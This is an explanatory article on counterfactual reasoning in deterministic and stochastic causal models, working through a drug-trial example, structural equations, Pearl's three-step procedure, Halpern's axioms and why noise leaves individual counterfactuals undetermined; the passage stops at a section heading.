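# Counterfactuals in deterministic and stochastic causal models

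## Counterfactual questions and causal models

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Judges rely on counterfactuals when they decide whether a factory's fumes made a worker ill, and doctors do when they ask whether a patient would have lived under another treatment. Researchers in statistics, computer science, economics and philosophy answer such questions methodically by building causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what influences what, and how. In a deterministic causal model, the causes of an outcome together determine what it will be, while in a stochastic one they determine only how probable it is.

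Everyday causal claims can be read deterministically or stochastically. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two translations of "Bringing an umbrella prevented me from getting wet": without the umbrella I would have got wet, or without it I would have been more likely to get wet. Epidemiologists mostly work with the second, which is much easier to support with data. This is a problem when someone wants an answer of the first kind but has data that support only the second.

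### One patient and three questions

Suppose 2,000 people with the same illness enter a randomised trial, and a coin flip decides who takes a new drug. Of the 1,000 who take it, 600 recover, and of the 1,000 who do not, 400 recover. Anna takes the drug and recovers. Would she have recovered without it?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished between seeing, doing and imagining, and counterfactual questions belong to the third. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives this distinction a full mathematical treatment.

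Questions about seeing are answered from records. Given that a patient in the trial files took the drug, the probability that the patient recovered is 60%. This is written P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.6, where X=1 means that the patient took the drug and Y=1 that the patient recovered.

Questions about doing concern the effects of a decision. A doctor has a new patient, similar to the people in the trial, and wants to know how likely recovery is if she prescribes the drug. This probability is written P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), where "do" means that somebody sets X from outside. It is also 60%, but only because a coin decided who took the drug. Outside a trial the two probabilities can differ widely. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure.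 Among those who take the drug 74% survive, against 32% of the rest. Yet if the doctors gave it to everybody only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody 40% would. The drug looks good because the doctors give it mainly to the resistant patients, the only ones it helps.

Anna's question is an example of imagining because it is about what would have happened, given what did happen. In symbols, it is P(Y₀=1 | X=1, Y=1), where Y₀ is the outcome Anna would have had without the drug.

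The probability that Anna would have recovered without treatment need not be 40%. That is the recovery rate among all the untreated patients, some of whom were presumably much sicker than Anna, and her recovery is itself evidence about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) distinguishes two questions about a patient who did not recover. If someone gave her the drug and then saw that she did not recover, the probability that she recovered is trivially zero. But if we know only that she did not recover, the probability that she would have recovered with the drug is not trivial, because her failure to recover is evidence about whether she took it and how strong her immune system is.

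The trial can't answer this either, because each patient either took the drug or went without it, so nobody saw both outcomes for the same person. We therefore don't know how many of the 600 patients who recovered on the drug would have recovered anyway. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain that randomisation reveals the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately, but not how the two outcomes pair up within people. They also distinguish imagining questions about a group, such as what share of the patients who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it, from those about an individual such as Anna, which take even stronger assumptions to answer.

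A case similar to Anna's appears in the legal literature. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) imagine Ann, who has a headache, and a large aspirin trial in which 30% recover with aspirin and 12% without. While Ann is deciding whether to take aspirin, those two rates are all she needs. Once she has taken it and the headache has gone, both events are known, and the only uncertainty is whether the aspirin caused the recovery. A court has to rule on this kind of question when a patient sues a drug company.

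In 2000, Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to stop at the effects of actions, as De Lara (2025) recounts in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*. That position is reasonable for choosing treatments but harder to defend in court. By 2017, Dawid and colleagues accepted that there was then no alternative to modelling what would have happened when asking what caused a particular outcome.

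### What a causal model contains

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each modelled variable, that fixes the variable from its direct causes and from background variables, together with a probability distribution over the background variables. For Anna's trial the modelled variables are X and Y, and a simple version might run as follows. Give each patient a severity score from 1 to 10, with all ten scores equally common. Then:

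- X = 1 if the coin lands heads, and 0 if it lands tails.
- Y = 1 if severity is at most 4 + 2X, and 0 otherwise.

Untreated patients recover when their severity is 4 or less, and 40% of them do. Treated patients recover when their severity is 6 or less, and 60% of them do. The equations are made up, and other equations would give the same two percentages.

The coin and the severity score are the background variables (noise terms), written U. The equations don't set their values, so the model doesn't explain why one patient is sicker than another. In practice, a background variable usually combines all the factors that affect the outcome but that the modeller left out, such as age, genes, diet and the dose of virus the patient caught.

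A unit is one individual case, here one patient. In a deterministic model, a unit amounts to one complete setting u of the background variables, such as "heads, severity 5", and the equations determine every other variable from u. We can safely treat Anna and her u as the same thing only if the background variables include everything about her that matters for recovery.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. To represent do(X=0), the modeller replaces the equation for X with X = 0 and leaves everything else unchanged. Anna's severity stays the same, and so does the rule connecting severity and treatment to recovery. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the knob of a gas grill is at high, but someone intervenes to force the flame to low. The meat comes out rare and the knob stays at high, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its usual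 causes.

The potential outcome Y_x is the value Y would take in a given unit if somebody set X to x. In the severity model each patient has two of them:

| Severity | Without the drug (Y₀) | With the drug (Y₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | recovers | recovers |
| 5 or 6 | does not recover | recovers |
| 7 to 10 | does not recover | does not recover |

One of the two potential outcomes, Y₀ and Y₁, always occurs. Anna took the drug and recovered, so her Y₁ is 1, and the remaining question is the value of her Y₀. We can answer it with a three-step computation on a model like this one.

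Averages over potential outcomes can hide effects on individuals. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a table showing whether each of twenty members of Zeus's family would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die.

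A causal Bayesian network contains only a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Anna's network has one arrow, from drug to recovery, and three probabilities: a 50% chance of getting the drug, a 60% chance of recovery with it and a 40% chance without it. The network does not include severity, and it has no equation that determines an individual patient's outcome.

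For the arrow to have causal meaning, Bareinboim and colleagues require, among other things, that the probability of an effect given its direct causes be the same whether those causes arose naturally or somebody imposed them. The coin flip ensures this in the trial. The condition would fail in the population where doctors choose who gets the drug, unless the modeller added resistance to the disease to the graph. When the condition holds, the network is enough to answer every question about seeing and doing, but it doesn't specify how Anna's outcome with the drug relates to her outcome without it.

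### Two readings of "60%"

A probability in a causal model can represent ignorance or chance. On the ignorance reading, each patient's outcome under each treatment is already fixed, and "60%" reflects our uncertainty about which outcome a given patient would have. The severity model works this way. On the chance reading, the outcome isn't fixed in advance, so two patients who are alike in every detail could take the same drug and have different outcomes.

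The same process can look deterministic or random depending on what the observer knows, so unpredictability alone is poor evidence of chance. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) describes a device with six possible results. Alice, who has no inside information, finds no pattern in single results and sees each of the six about a sixth of the time, so she reasonably concludes that the device is random. Bob, an engineer, knows the position of a pin inside it and can predict every result. Random number generators in computers similarly use a fixed formula to produce numbers that appear random.

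Chance is nonetheless sometimes the natural assumption. The statistical paper *Russian roulette* (2024) treats spinning the cylinder as part of the "treatment" and assumes that no characteristic of the player predicts where it stops, though precise measurements of the spin might. The clearest case is quantum mechanics, where, on the usual interpretation, no amount of extra data about a system would remove the uncertainty.

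Economists face the same choice when they model human behaviour. In *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, De Paula and Tamer (2026) point out that a reminder may make someone more likely to enrol in a programme without making it certain, and that people asked how likely they are to buy a service often give answers between 0% and 100%. Those answers suggest that choices may be stochastic, but a person can also be unsure about a decision that existing facts already determine.

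Both readings give the same predictions about groups. Of 1,000 new patients who will not get the drug, about 400 will recover whether their outcomes are already fixed or each has a 40% chance of recovery. If half have a 70% chance and half a 10% chance, the average is still 40% and the expected number is still 400. To predict this number, the doctor needs only the average, which the trial measures. According to *Causal Inference*, estimates and confidence intervals for a large population are also the same whether individual outcomes are fixed or chancy. Only the confidence intervals for the effect among the actual participants differ.

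De Paula and Tamer reach a parallel result for data that record each person once. Observing the same people repeatedly adds information, but it can only test whether each person responds the same way every time. If someone responds on Monday but not on Thursday, the response might be subject to chance, or something unrecorded might have changed in between.

The reading can matter a good deal for Anna. If her outcomes were fixed, there is a fact about whether she would have recovered without the drug, and a better record of her condition could in principle reveal it. If recovery involved real chance, a complete record of Anna on the morning she took the drug might not settle this question. One would then have to decide whether to carry the luck she actually had over into the imagined case without the drug or to let chance operate afresh there.

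### Where the ambiguity comes from

Two people who disagree about whether Anna would have recovered may be disagreeing about any of four things, and they call for different remedies.

People asking the same counterfactual question may have different suppositions in mind. "Without the drug" could mean a placebo, an older drug or no treatment at all. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, Ann takes two aspirins, but the alternative might have been no pills, an extra aspirin, a different painkiller, or lying down with a damp towel on her forehead. The actual treatment can also be loosely specified. In an example from *Causal Inference*, Zeus might survive a transplant by one surgeon and die after the same operation by another, so the question of what would happen if he had a transplant has no single answer until someone names the surgeon. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* says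 a clear question needs a particular person or population, a list of the alternative actions, and an outcome at a specified time.

The answer also depends on why Anna would not have taken the drug. If the coin had landed tails, her illness would have been just as it was. If she had skipped the drug because she already felt better, her illness would have been milder, and she might well have recovered for that reason. Philosophers call this second reading backtracking because it also changes the causes of the supposed change. Defining the supposition as an intervention rules out backtracking. These are all ambiguities of wording, and more careful wording removes them.

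They may also agree on the supposition but lack information about the unit. Suppose the severity model is correct and everyone accepts it. Anna's recovery shows that her severity was 6 or less, but whether she needed the drug depends on whether it was above 4. A blood test from the day she joined the trial might settle the question.

A blood test cannot settle whether Anna would have recovered without the drug if the mechanism is in doubt. If the test puts her severity at 5, the severity model implies that she would not have recovered. But the trial does not establish that model, and a rival that reproduces the same 60% and 40% can imply the opposite. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the drug and the illness work, which the trial alone cannot supply, however large it is.

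The last possibility is that the outcome really does depend partly on chance. Beckers (2025), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects as unrealistic the standard assumption that the actual world determines a single counterfactual world for each intervention. If Beckers is right about illnesses like Anna's, two people could agree on the wording of the question and know everything about her condition and how the drug works, and there would still be no single outcome for them to identify. This is hard to distinguish from a missing measurement, because in both cases patients who seem alike fare differently. The usual response is to measure something else, which helps only if there is something else to find.

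## How a deterministic model gives one answer

In a deterministic model, the potential outcome Y_x(u) is the solution for Y when the equation for X is replaced with X = x and the background values are kept at u. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines a counterfactual this way, as Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u), where M is the original model and M_x is the same model with the new equation for X.

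In the severity model of Anna's trial, for example, Y₀(u) = 0 if u includes a severity of 5.

### Why there is only one solution

A model has no feedback if we can list its variables so that each one depends only on background variables and on variables earlier in the list. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, calls such models recursive or acyclic, and points out that for a given u we can solve them by working down the list. The first variable depends only on u, so its equation returns one value. Each later variable depends only on u and on values already found, so its equation also returns one value. Replacing an equation with a constant can only remove arrows from the graph, so it can't create a loop, and the altered model also has exactly one solution.

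The argument fails when X affects Y and Y affects X, although such a model can still have a single solution. In one of Halpern's examples, X and Y can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the equations are X = Y and Y = −X. The only solution is X = 0, Y = 0, and setting X to 1 gives Y = −1. If the variables can only be 0 or 1 and the equations are X = Y and Y = X, then both 0, 0 and 1, 1 are solutions, and the equations don't determine which one holds. If the second equation is Y = 1 − X instead, there is no solution. Halpern counts a counterfactual as true when it holds in every solution, so in this last model "X would be 0" and "X would be 1" are both trivially true.

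Supply and demand affect each other, and so do populations of rabbits and wolves. Halpern suggests reading the solutions of equations for such variables as equilibria, of which there may be several or none. Adding time, so that each variable responds to the earlier values of the others, makes the solution unique again. For example, suppose X copies the last value of Y, and Y becomes 1 minus the last value of X. Starting from (0, 0), the pair (X, Y) moves to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), and the cycle repeats forever. The model gives one answer for the value of X at step three, even though X never settles on a value.

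### Abduction, action and prediction

The definition takes u as given, but we usually have to infer u from what we observe. Pearl's procedure therefore has three steps. Abduction infers the background values from the evidence, action replaces the equation for X with a constant, and prediction solves the altered model.

A linear example of Pearl's concerns a student's encouragement X, homework H and exam score Y. Suppose each is on a scale where 0 is the average student. The equations are:

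- X = U_X
- H = 0.5X + U_H
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

One student has X = 0.5, homework H = 1 and score Y = 1.5. What would her score have been if she had done twice as much homework? *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) works through the same numbers.

1. Abduction: U_X = 0.5, U_H = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and U_Y = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
2. Action: replace the homework equation with H = 2. Encouragement stays at 0.5.
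3. Prediction: Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

The term U_Y stands for everything else that affected her score, such as sleep or a lucky choice of questions. The calculation keeps it unchanged, which makes her counterfactual different from a forecast. If the background variables average zero, a randomly chosen student made to do two units of homework has an expected score of 0.8, or 1.15 if the student's encouragement is 0.5. Her counterfactual score is 1.90 because she actually scored 0.75 higher than the equations alone would predict.

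We can find her counterfactual score without knowing the background terms. They are added on, so they cancel, and one extra unit of homework adds 0.4 to whatever she scored. This shortcut doesn't work in the severity model, because whether the drug helps depends on the patient's severity.

Changing one variable also changes the variables downstream of it. If the student's encouragement had been 1 instead of 0.5, her homework would have risen to 1.25 and her score to 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.95.

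Abduction can change an answer. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) describes a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin correctly and loses one otherwise. An experiment would show that heads and tails each win half the time, so the choice of guess makes no difference on average. But a player who guessed heads and won knows that the coin landed heads, so guessing tails would have lost, provided that the guess doesn't affect the coin.

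When the evidence leaves several values of u possible, abduction gives each a probability. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) restates the rule that the probability of the counterfactual is the updated probability that u has a value that would produce the outcome in the altered model. Anna recovered on the drug, so her severity is from 1 to 6, with each value equally likely. She would have recovered without the drug at four of those six severities, so the severity model gives her a two-thirds chance of recovering anyway, compared with the 40% recovery rate among untreated patients in the trial.

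According to Pearl, computing a counterfactual requires both the equations and the distribution of the background variables, so a causal graph alone is not enough. A causal Bayesian network also falls short because it lacks the equations. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, and that the answers depend strongly on how the noise enters the equations.

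### Rules that every answer obeys

In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, Galles and Pearl (1998) identified a few general rules that counterfactuals computed this way obey. Below, x can stand for the settings of several variables at once, and W and Y are different variables.

- **Effectiveness:** X_{x,w}(u) = x. If someone sets X to x, then X is x, whatever else they set.
- **Composition:** if W_x(u) = w, then Y_{x,w}(u) = Y_x(u). If W would be w anyway once someone sets X to x, setting W to w as well makes no difference to Y.
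- **Reversibility:** if Y_{x,w}(u) = y and W_{x,y}(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. If setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y is y when someone sets only X.

The student's encouragement of 0.5 led her to do one unit of homework, so by composition, her score would still have been 1.5 if she had been forced to do that amount. Composition also explains why Anna's Y₁ is the outcome in her record.

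Reversibility is mainly of interest where there is feedback. Suppose that fixing a shop's price at 10 would make it sell 50 units, and fixing its sales at 50 would make the price 10. Then if nobody fixes either, the price is 10 and the shop sells 50. Halpern's proof compares the world where someone sets X and W with the world where someone sets X and Y. X, W and Y have the same values in both worlds, and every other variable follows the same equations, so if solutions are unique the two worlds are identical. This world satisfies Y's equation, which the first intervention left unchanged, and W's equation, which the second left unchanged. It is therefore also the solution when someone sets only X.

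The proof requires the equations to have a unique solution. If the equations are X = Y and Y = X, setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but both could be 0 if nobody intervenes.

Halpern showed that these three rules, together with ordinary logic and the requirement that each variable take exactly one value, are enough to prove every statement that holds in all models with unique solutions. For acyclic models, a rule against loops of influence can replace reversibility, which then follows from the other rules. Galles and Pearl had already proved a version of this result for models with a fixed causal order, but Halpern noted that their proof used "or" and "not", which their formal language seems to have lacked.

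### Closest worlds

In 1973, before causal models became popular, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A is true. This leaves open what makes one world closer than another.

In acyclic models, the equations determine which world is closest. Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, imagines a forest in which lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match and a fire starts. In the closest world without the match, lightning still strikes, and there is a fire if either cause is enough but not if both are needed. Halpern proved that every acyclic model corresponds to a closest-world structure in which the same counterfactuals are true. He also proved the converse for a subclass of those structures, which, like acyclic models, he calls recursive.

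Outside that subclass, each approach allows counterfactuals that the other rules out. Reversibility, for example, can fail in Lewis's framework. Suppose three variables can each be 0 or 1 and are all 0 in the actual world. In the nearest alternative world their values are 1, 0, 0, and in the next nearest they are 1, 1, 1. If the first two variables were 1, the third would be 1, and if the first and third were 1, the second would be 1. Reversibility then requires that the second would be 1 if the first were 1, but in the nearest world where the first is 1, the second is 0.

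Conversely, some models with feedback have unique solutions that no ordering of worlds can reproduce. In Halpern's example, setting X₁ to 1 makes X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0, setting X₂ to 1 makes X₃ = 1 and X₁ = 0, and setting X₃ to 1 makes X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. If X₁ is 1 in the closest world where at least one of the three is 1, then that world is also the closest one with X₁ = 1, so X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0. But since X₂ = 1 there, it is also the closest world with X₂ = 1, so X₃ = 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out X₂ = 1 or X₃ = 1 in that world.

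Halpern knows of no real situation that needs a model like this, and suspects that the feedback models people actually use will fit Lewis's framework. So for most purposes the disagreement is about whether similarity between worlds or mechanisms should come first, and Pearl thinks mechanisms should. Kit Fine had objected to Lewis's account with the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". A world in which someone had disconnected the button, so that no war followed, looks much more like ours, which seems to make the sentence false. Pearl replies that disconnecting the button is not part of the smallest change needed to have Nixon press it. In a causal model, that change replaces the equation for pressing and leaves the equations for the wiring as they were.

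### A salary with two answers

Determinism guarantees an answer once someone has specified the equations and the intervention, but an ordinary "if" clause can leave many of those details out.

The online post *Ambiguous Counterfactuals* considers a job candidate whose salary depends on education and experience. Suppose S = 4E + 2X, with S in thousands, and the candidate has five years of each, so the salary is 30. What would it have been with no education? It depends on what the candidate would have done instead:

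| | Experience does not depend on education | Ten years to divide between school and work |
|---|---|---|
| Education | E = U_E | E = U_E |
| Experience | X = U_X | X = U_T − E |
| Salary | S = 4E + 2X | S = 4E + 2X |
| This candidate's background values | U_E = 5, U_X = 5 | U_E = 5, U_T = 10 |
| If E had been 0 | X = 5, S = 10 | X = 10, S = 20 |

Both models are acyclic, fit the candidate's record perfectly and share the same salary equation, but only one has an arrow from education to experience.

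The answer depends partly on which question we ask. Even if the second model is right, we can ask what the salary would have been with no education and still only five years of work, which is do(E=0, X=5), and the answer is 10. But two people who both mean do(E=0) might disagree about whether this candidate would have spent the extra years working, and clearer wording won't resolve that factual disagreement. The post suggests that whether they would have worked could depend on the country, since people in poor countries who leave school have to work, while those in rich countries might play video games. If we thought the chance of working was one third, the answer would be 20 with probability one third and 10 with probability two thirds.

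### When the supposition is "one or two"

"If the student had done two or three units of homework" makes sense in English, but it doesn't give a single constant to replace the homework equation. She would have scored 1.90 with two units and 2.30 with three.

*Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) examines what happens if we insist on a single number. In one example, some visitors to a town with three restaurants have a terrible meal at the first and wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the others. Drivers take 80% of passengers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others. Scaling up the remaining percentages seems natural, and gives each of the other two a 50% chance.

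But suppose the third restaurant pays one in ten drivers to take everybody there. The other drivers go to the first restaurant eight times out of nine and otherwise to the second. This produces the same 80%, 10% and 10%. If all drivers now have to avoid the first restaurant but otherwise keep to their preferences, 90% will go to the second and 10% to the third.

Pearl's calculation is for a randomly chosen driver, but the visitors know that theirs took them to the first restaurant. Drivers on the payroll never go there, so theirs must have been one of the others, who would certainly have gone to the second. The same overall percentages are therefore compatible with an answer of 50%, 90% or 100%, depending on what we assume about drivers and whether we use the evidence from the actual ride.

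Pearl gives the opposing view through an imaginary defender of "imaging", a rule that moves the probability of each world the supposition rules out to the closest remaining worlds. The defender argues that it is rational to use the 50% answer until we have reason to believe there are two types of driver. The defender also notes that other counterfactual probabilities depend on unknown mechanisms, and Pearl calls those "unidentified" rather than undefined. Pearl replies that without more information we can give only a range, from the chance of a good meal at one restaurant to the chance at the other, and that a full model would include how drivers respond to having fewer options. This seems right. "If we had told the driver to avoid the first restaurant" describes a single intervention on the driver's instructions, so a model needs a variable for those instructions before it can give an answer.

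### Changing the causes as well

When an intervention sets the student's homework to two units, her encouragement stays at 0.5. In a backtracking reading, we instead consider what would have led her to do two units. If the reason was more encouragement, with everything else about her unchanged, then 0.5X + 0.75 = 2, so X = 2.5. Her score would then have been 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 3.30, instead of the 1.90 under the intervention. If the reason was something that affected only her homework, U_H would have been 1.75 and her score would again have been 1.90.

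Backtracking can therefore give a definite answer too, but only with an extra rule about which causes change and by how much. The equations don't contain this rule.

The interventional reading can sound odd when the supposition is about an effect. "If she had scored 2, she would have done more homework" is a natural remark, but replacing the score equation with Y = 2 leaves her homework at one unit. Some "if" sentences call for neither replacing an equation nor reasoning back from an effect to its cause. Pearl contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Most people accept the first and reject the second. In the first, we keep the fact that Kennedy died and add a supposition about who killed him. In the second, we go back to before the shot, stop Oswald, and let events continue without assuming that Kennedy dies.

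Pearl argues for leaving the past unchanged because a world whose history differs from ours at several points needs more changes to its mechanisms than one where only the last mechanism before the action differs. This argument works against histories with many separate alterations. It is less persuasive against backtracking through the background variables, which breaks none of the original model's equations, as the student with U_H = 1.75 shows.

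A better reason to read counterfactuals as interventions is that this matches how we make decisions. Someone deciding whether to do more homework can't change how much encouragement she has already had, so she should compare her options with that held constant. When we are working out what probably happened earlier, we often want the backtracking reading instead. Pearl accepts that the evidence is mixed on whether people's judgements follow the structural theory.

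### When small errors ruin the answer

The equations of a chaotic system determine a single history, actual or counterfactual, for each starting point, but tiny differences in the starting point grow until the histories no longer resemble each other. If an error grows tenfold every hundred steps, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends useful prediction by only a hundred steps.

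Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested this on three simulated systems. Two were chaotic, the Lorenz system (three equations for a simplified model of air currents) and the similar Rössler system. The third was logistic growth, in which a population rises and then levels off. They generated a path with random disturbances at each step and added measurement noise to the record. In the abduction step, they used this record to estimate the true path, the parameters and the disturbances, with a method that tracks many candidate values and favours those that fit the data. Then they asked what would have happened from a slightly different start. For the chaotic systems, they shifted one of the three starting coordinates by 0.0001.

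For the Lorenz system, the computed counterfactual paths left the reference path at around step 500 when the researchers used the true parameters, around step 300 with their best estimates, and around step 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range that the data left plausible. Their reconstruction of the actual path remained accurate, so a good fit to the record did not indicate how accurate the counterfactual was. For logistic growth, they changed the starting value from 10 to 20, and the counterfactuals stayed close to the reference when the parameters were known or nearly right. With randomly drawn parameters, the paths spread out, but the system still settled by around step 1,000.

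These step counts need some caution because the reference path had no random disturbances, while the counterfactual paths carried over the estimated ones. Under Pearl's definition, the correct counterfactual would include the actual disturbances, so some of the gap comes from the choice of reference rather than from errors in abduction. A cleaner test would rerun the true equations from the new start with the true disturbances. The simulations do show that results are much worse when the parameters are uncertain, even though the researchers knew the exact form of the equations, which is rare outside a simulation.

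### What "well defined" means

Researchers disagree about which counterfactuals are well defined. Pearl gives the example of an equation in which a fire starts only if there is both oxygen and a lit match. He complains that the orthodox potential-outcomes school, which starts from treatments an experimenter could assign, would reject questions about what would have happened without oxygen, because oxygen is practically impossible to manipulate. Pearl thinks the equation is enough to define a counterfactual, and it treats oxygen and the match alike.

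A deterministic model can give a wrong answer when one of its variables lumps together different things, as "transplant" does if the result depends on the surgeon. The counterfactual is still well defined in the model, with one value for each patient, but the model is too coarse for the question, and that value may be wrong for every surgeon in the hospital.

A counterfactual is well defined relative to a deterministic model, a unit and a specified intervention if the equations have exactly one solution for Y after we put in the intervention's constants and the unit's background values. Acyclic models always meet this condition. The candidate's salary had two answers because there were two models, and the taxi ride had several because the supposition did not specify an intervention.

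A deterministic model can give a single answer that nobody is able to find. For example, the path of a Lorenz system from a slightly different starting point is well defined, but after enough steps nobody can compute it from realistic measurements. The answer may also be wrong about the world, since a computation can be exact even when the equations are wrong.

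## Why noise leaves the answer open

Noise makes Anna's question hard because we don't know the values of her background variables. Even with the right equations, we can usually give only a probability that she would have recovered without the drug. Noise also keeps the trial from revealing the right equations, so people who have read the same results can disagree about that probability.

### A known model and an unknown patient

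Under the severity model, Anna had a two-thirds chance of recovering without the drug, so everyone who accepts the model will agree on a one-third chance that she needed it. The noise here leaves us uncertain whether she did, but the model still gives a definite probability.

That one third is an example of what Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. For Anna, this is

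P(Y₀=0 | X=1, Y=1).

The probability of necessity matters in court. Tian and Pearl cite the usual standard that a plaintiff should win only if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the injury, which means the probability of necessity must be above one half. The arithmetic is the same whether the outcome is a recovery or an injury.

### Three models that fit one trial

Suppose we have only the trial's figures of 60% and 40%. Each patient belongs to one of four response types, defined by the patient's outcome under each treatment. The drug may help the patient, the drug may harm the patient, the patient may recover either way, or the patient may not recover either way.

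Let a be the share of patients who recover with or without the drug. The 0.6 who recover with the drug are those who recover either way plus those it helps, so it helps 0.6 − a. The 0.4 who recover without the drug are those who recover either way plus those it harms, so it harms 0.4 − a. The remaining patients recover neither way, and their share is 1 − a − (0.6 − a) − (0.4 − a) = a. No share can be negative, so a can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

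Anna took the drug and recovered, so she either recovers either way or is someone the drug helped. Together these types make up 0.6 of the patients, and because a coin decided who got the drug, they make up the same share of the treated group. Her probability of necessity is therefore

(0.6 − a) / 0.6.

The trial results don't contain a. Here are three possible values, with the number of patients of each type per 1,000:

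| | a = 0.4 | a = 0.24 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 400 | 240 | 0 |
| Helped | 200 | 360 | 600 |
| Harmed | 0 | 160 | 400 |
| Recovers neither way | 400 | 240 | 0 |
| Recoveries if all 1,000 take the drug | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Recoveries if none of them do | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Anna's probability of necessity | one third | three fifths | 1 |

With a = 0.4 we have the severity model, in which the drug never harms anyone.

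With a = 0.24, a patient's outcome with the drug is independent of the same patient's outcome without it. We could write this model with two independent background variables, one that determines the outcome with the drug and another that determines the outcome without it. The share who recover either way is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Independence is a substantive assumption, although people sometimes treat it as the neutral choice for a random process.

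With a = 0, the drug changes the outcome for every patient. Perhaps 60% of patients have a strain of the illness that clears up only with the drug, and the rest have a strain that clears up only without it. Anna recovered on the drug, so she must have the first strain, and she would certainly have stayed ill without the drug.

The two-strain story is far-fetched for most drugs, but it is consistent with everything in the trial. Expanding the trial to two million patients would measure the 60% and 40% more precisely but leave a just as uncertain. The probability of necessity is above one half exactly when a is below 0.3, so if the outcome were an injury and a court had only this trial to go on, the verdict would depend on a, which the trial doesn't measure.

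*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1994) makes the same point with an example about parties. Bob goes to 90% of the parties his friend attends and 10% of those she misses. Last night neither of them went. Would Bob have gone if she had? If only being ill or busy ever keeps him away from her parties, Balke and Pearl put the probability at 90%. But if only being angry with her keeps him away, and he does the opposite of whatever she does when he is angry, then he wasn't angry last night, since both stayed home, and he would certainly have gone.

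The 90% is slightly too high if illness keeps Bob at home whatever his friend does, because his absence is then some evidence that he was ill. Out of 100 parties, he would be ill for 10, follow his friend's lead for 80, and go regardless for 10. His absence last night rules out the 10 he would attend regardless, and he would have gone with her in 80 of the remaining 90, or about 89%.

### Counting response types

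Balke and Pearl show that using only four types loses no generality, even though the background variables in a real illness could include thousands of genes and years of diet. A patient's background values turn the equation for Y into a rule that assigns an outcome to each treatment. Patients with the same rule are interchangeable for every question about the drug and recovery, even if their genes are very different, so we can group background settings by the rule they produce. With a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, there are only four rules. Every acyclic model of Anna's trial, however complicated, therefore reduces to four shares of patients, one for each rule, that add up to 1.

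If doctors rather than a coin had decided who got the drug, the response types could be distributed differently among the treated and the untreated. Balke and Pearl deal with this by giving the treatment variable its own response types and allowing them to correlate with the outcome's.

The four unknown shares satisfy three equations. All four add up to 1, two of them add up to the recovery rate with the drug, and two add up to the recovery rate without it. This leaves one number, a, undetermined. Watching patients in the trial and intervening on them give the same two rates, so doing both doesn't add a fourth equation.

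The gap grows quickly as the treatment and outcome have more possible values. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, point out that if each can take n values, there are nⁿ rules from treatment to outcome. With three doses and three grades of recovery, for example, there are 27 response types. Their shares must add up to 1, so 26 are free. The trial measures two independent percentages for each dose, six in total, which leaves 20 numbers undetermined. With four doses and four grades, there are 256 types and 243 undetermined numbers.

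Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment with no average effect, where the survival rate is 50% with or without it. One patient took it and died. In one model, the treatment affects no one, so this patient would have died anyway. In another, it saves half the patients and kills the other half, so this patient would have survived without it. The probability that the patient would have survived without the treatment is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, and no trial of the treatment could distinguish the two models.

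*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information in larger systems. Anna's a can be any number in a range, so there are infinitely many possibilities. To get a finite count, Emadi constructs families of models with only yes-or-no variables and a limited set of allowed equations. Suppose someone has run every possible experiment, setting any combination of variables to any values, and knows all the resulting probabilities exactly. In one family with 20 variables, 1,024 different sets of counterfactual answers still fit those probabilities. In another family of the same size, there can be 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Emadi chose these families because they are bad cases, so real systems may be less ambiguous, but they show that the ambiguity can grow much faster than the number of variables.

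### Alice's dose and three ways to pair outcomes

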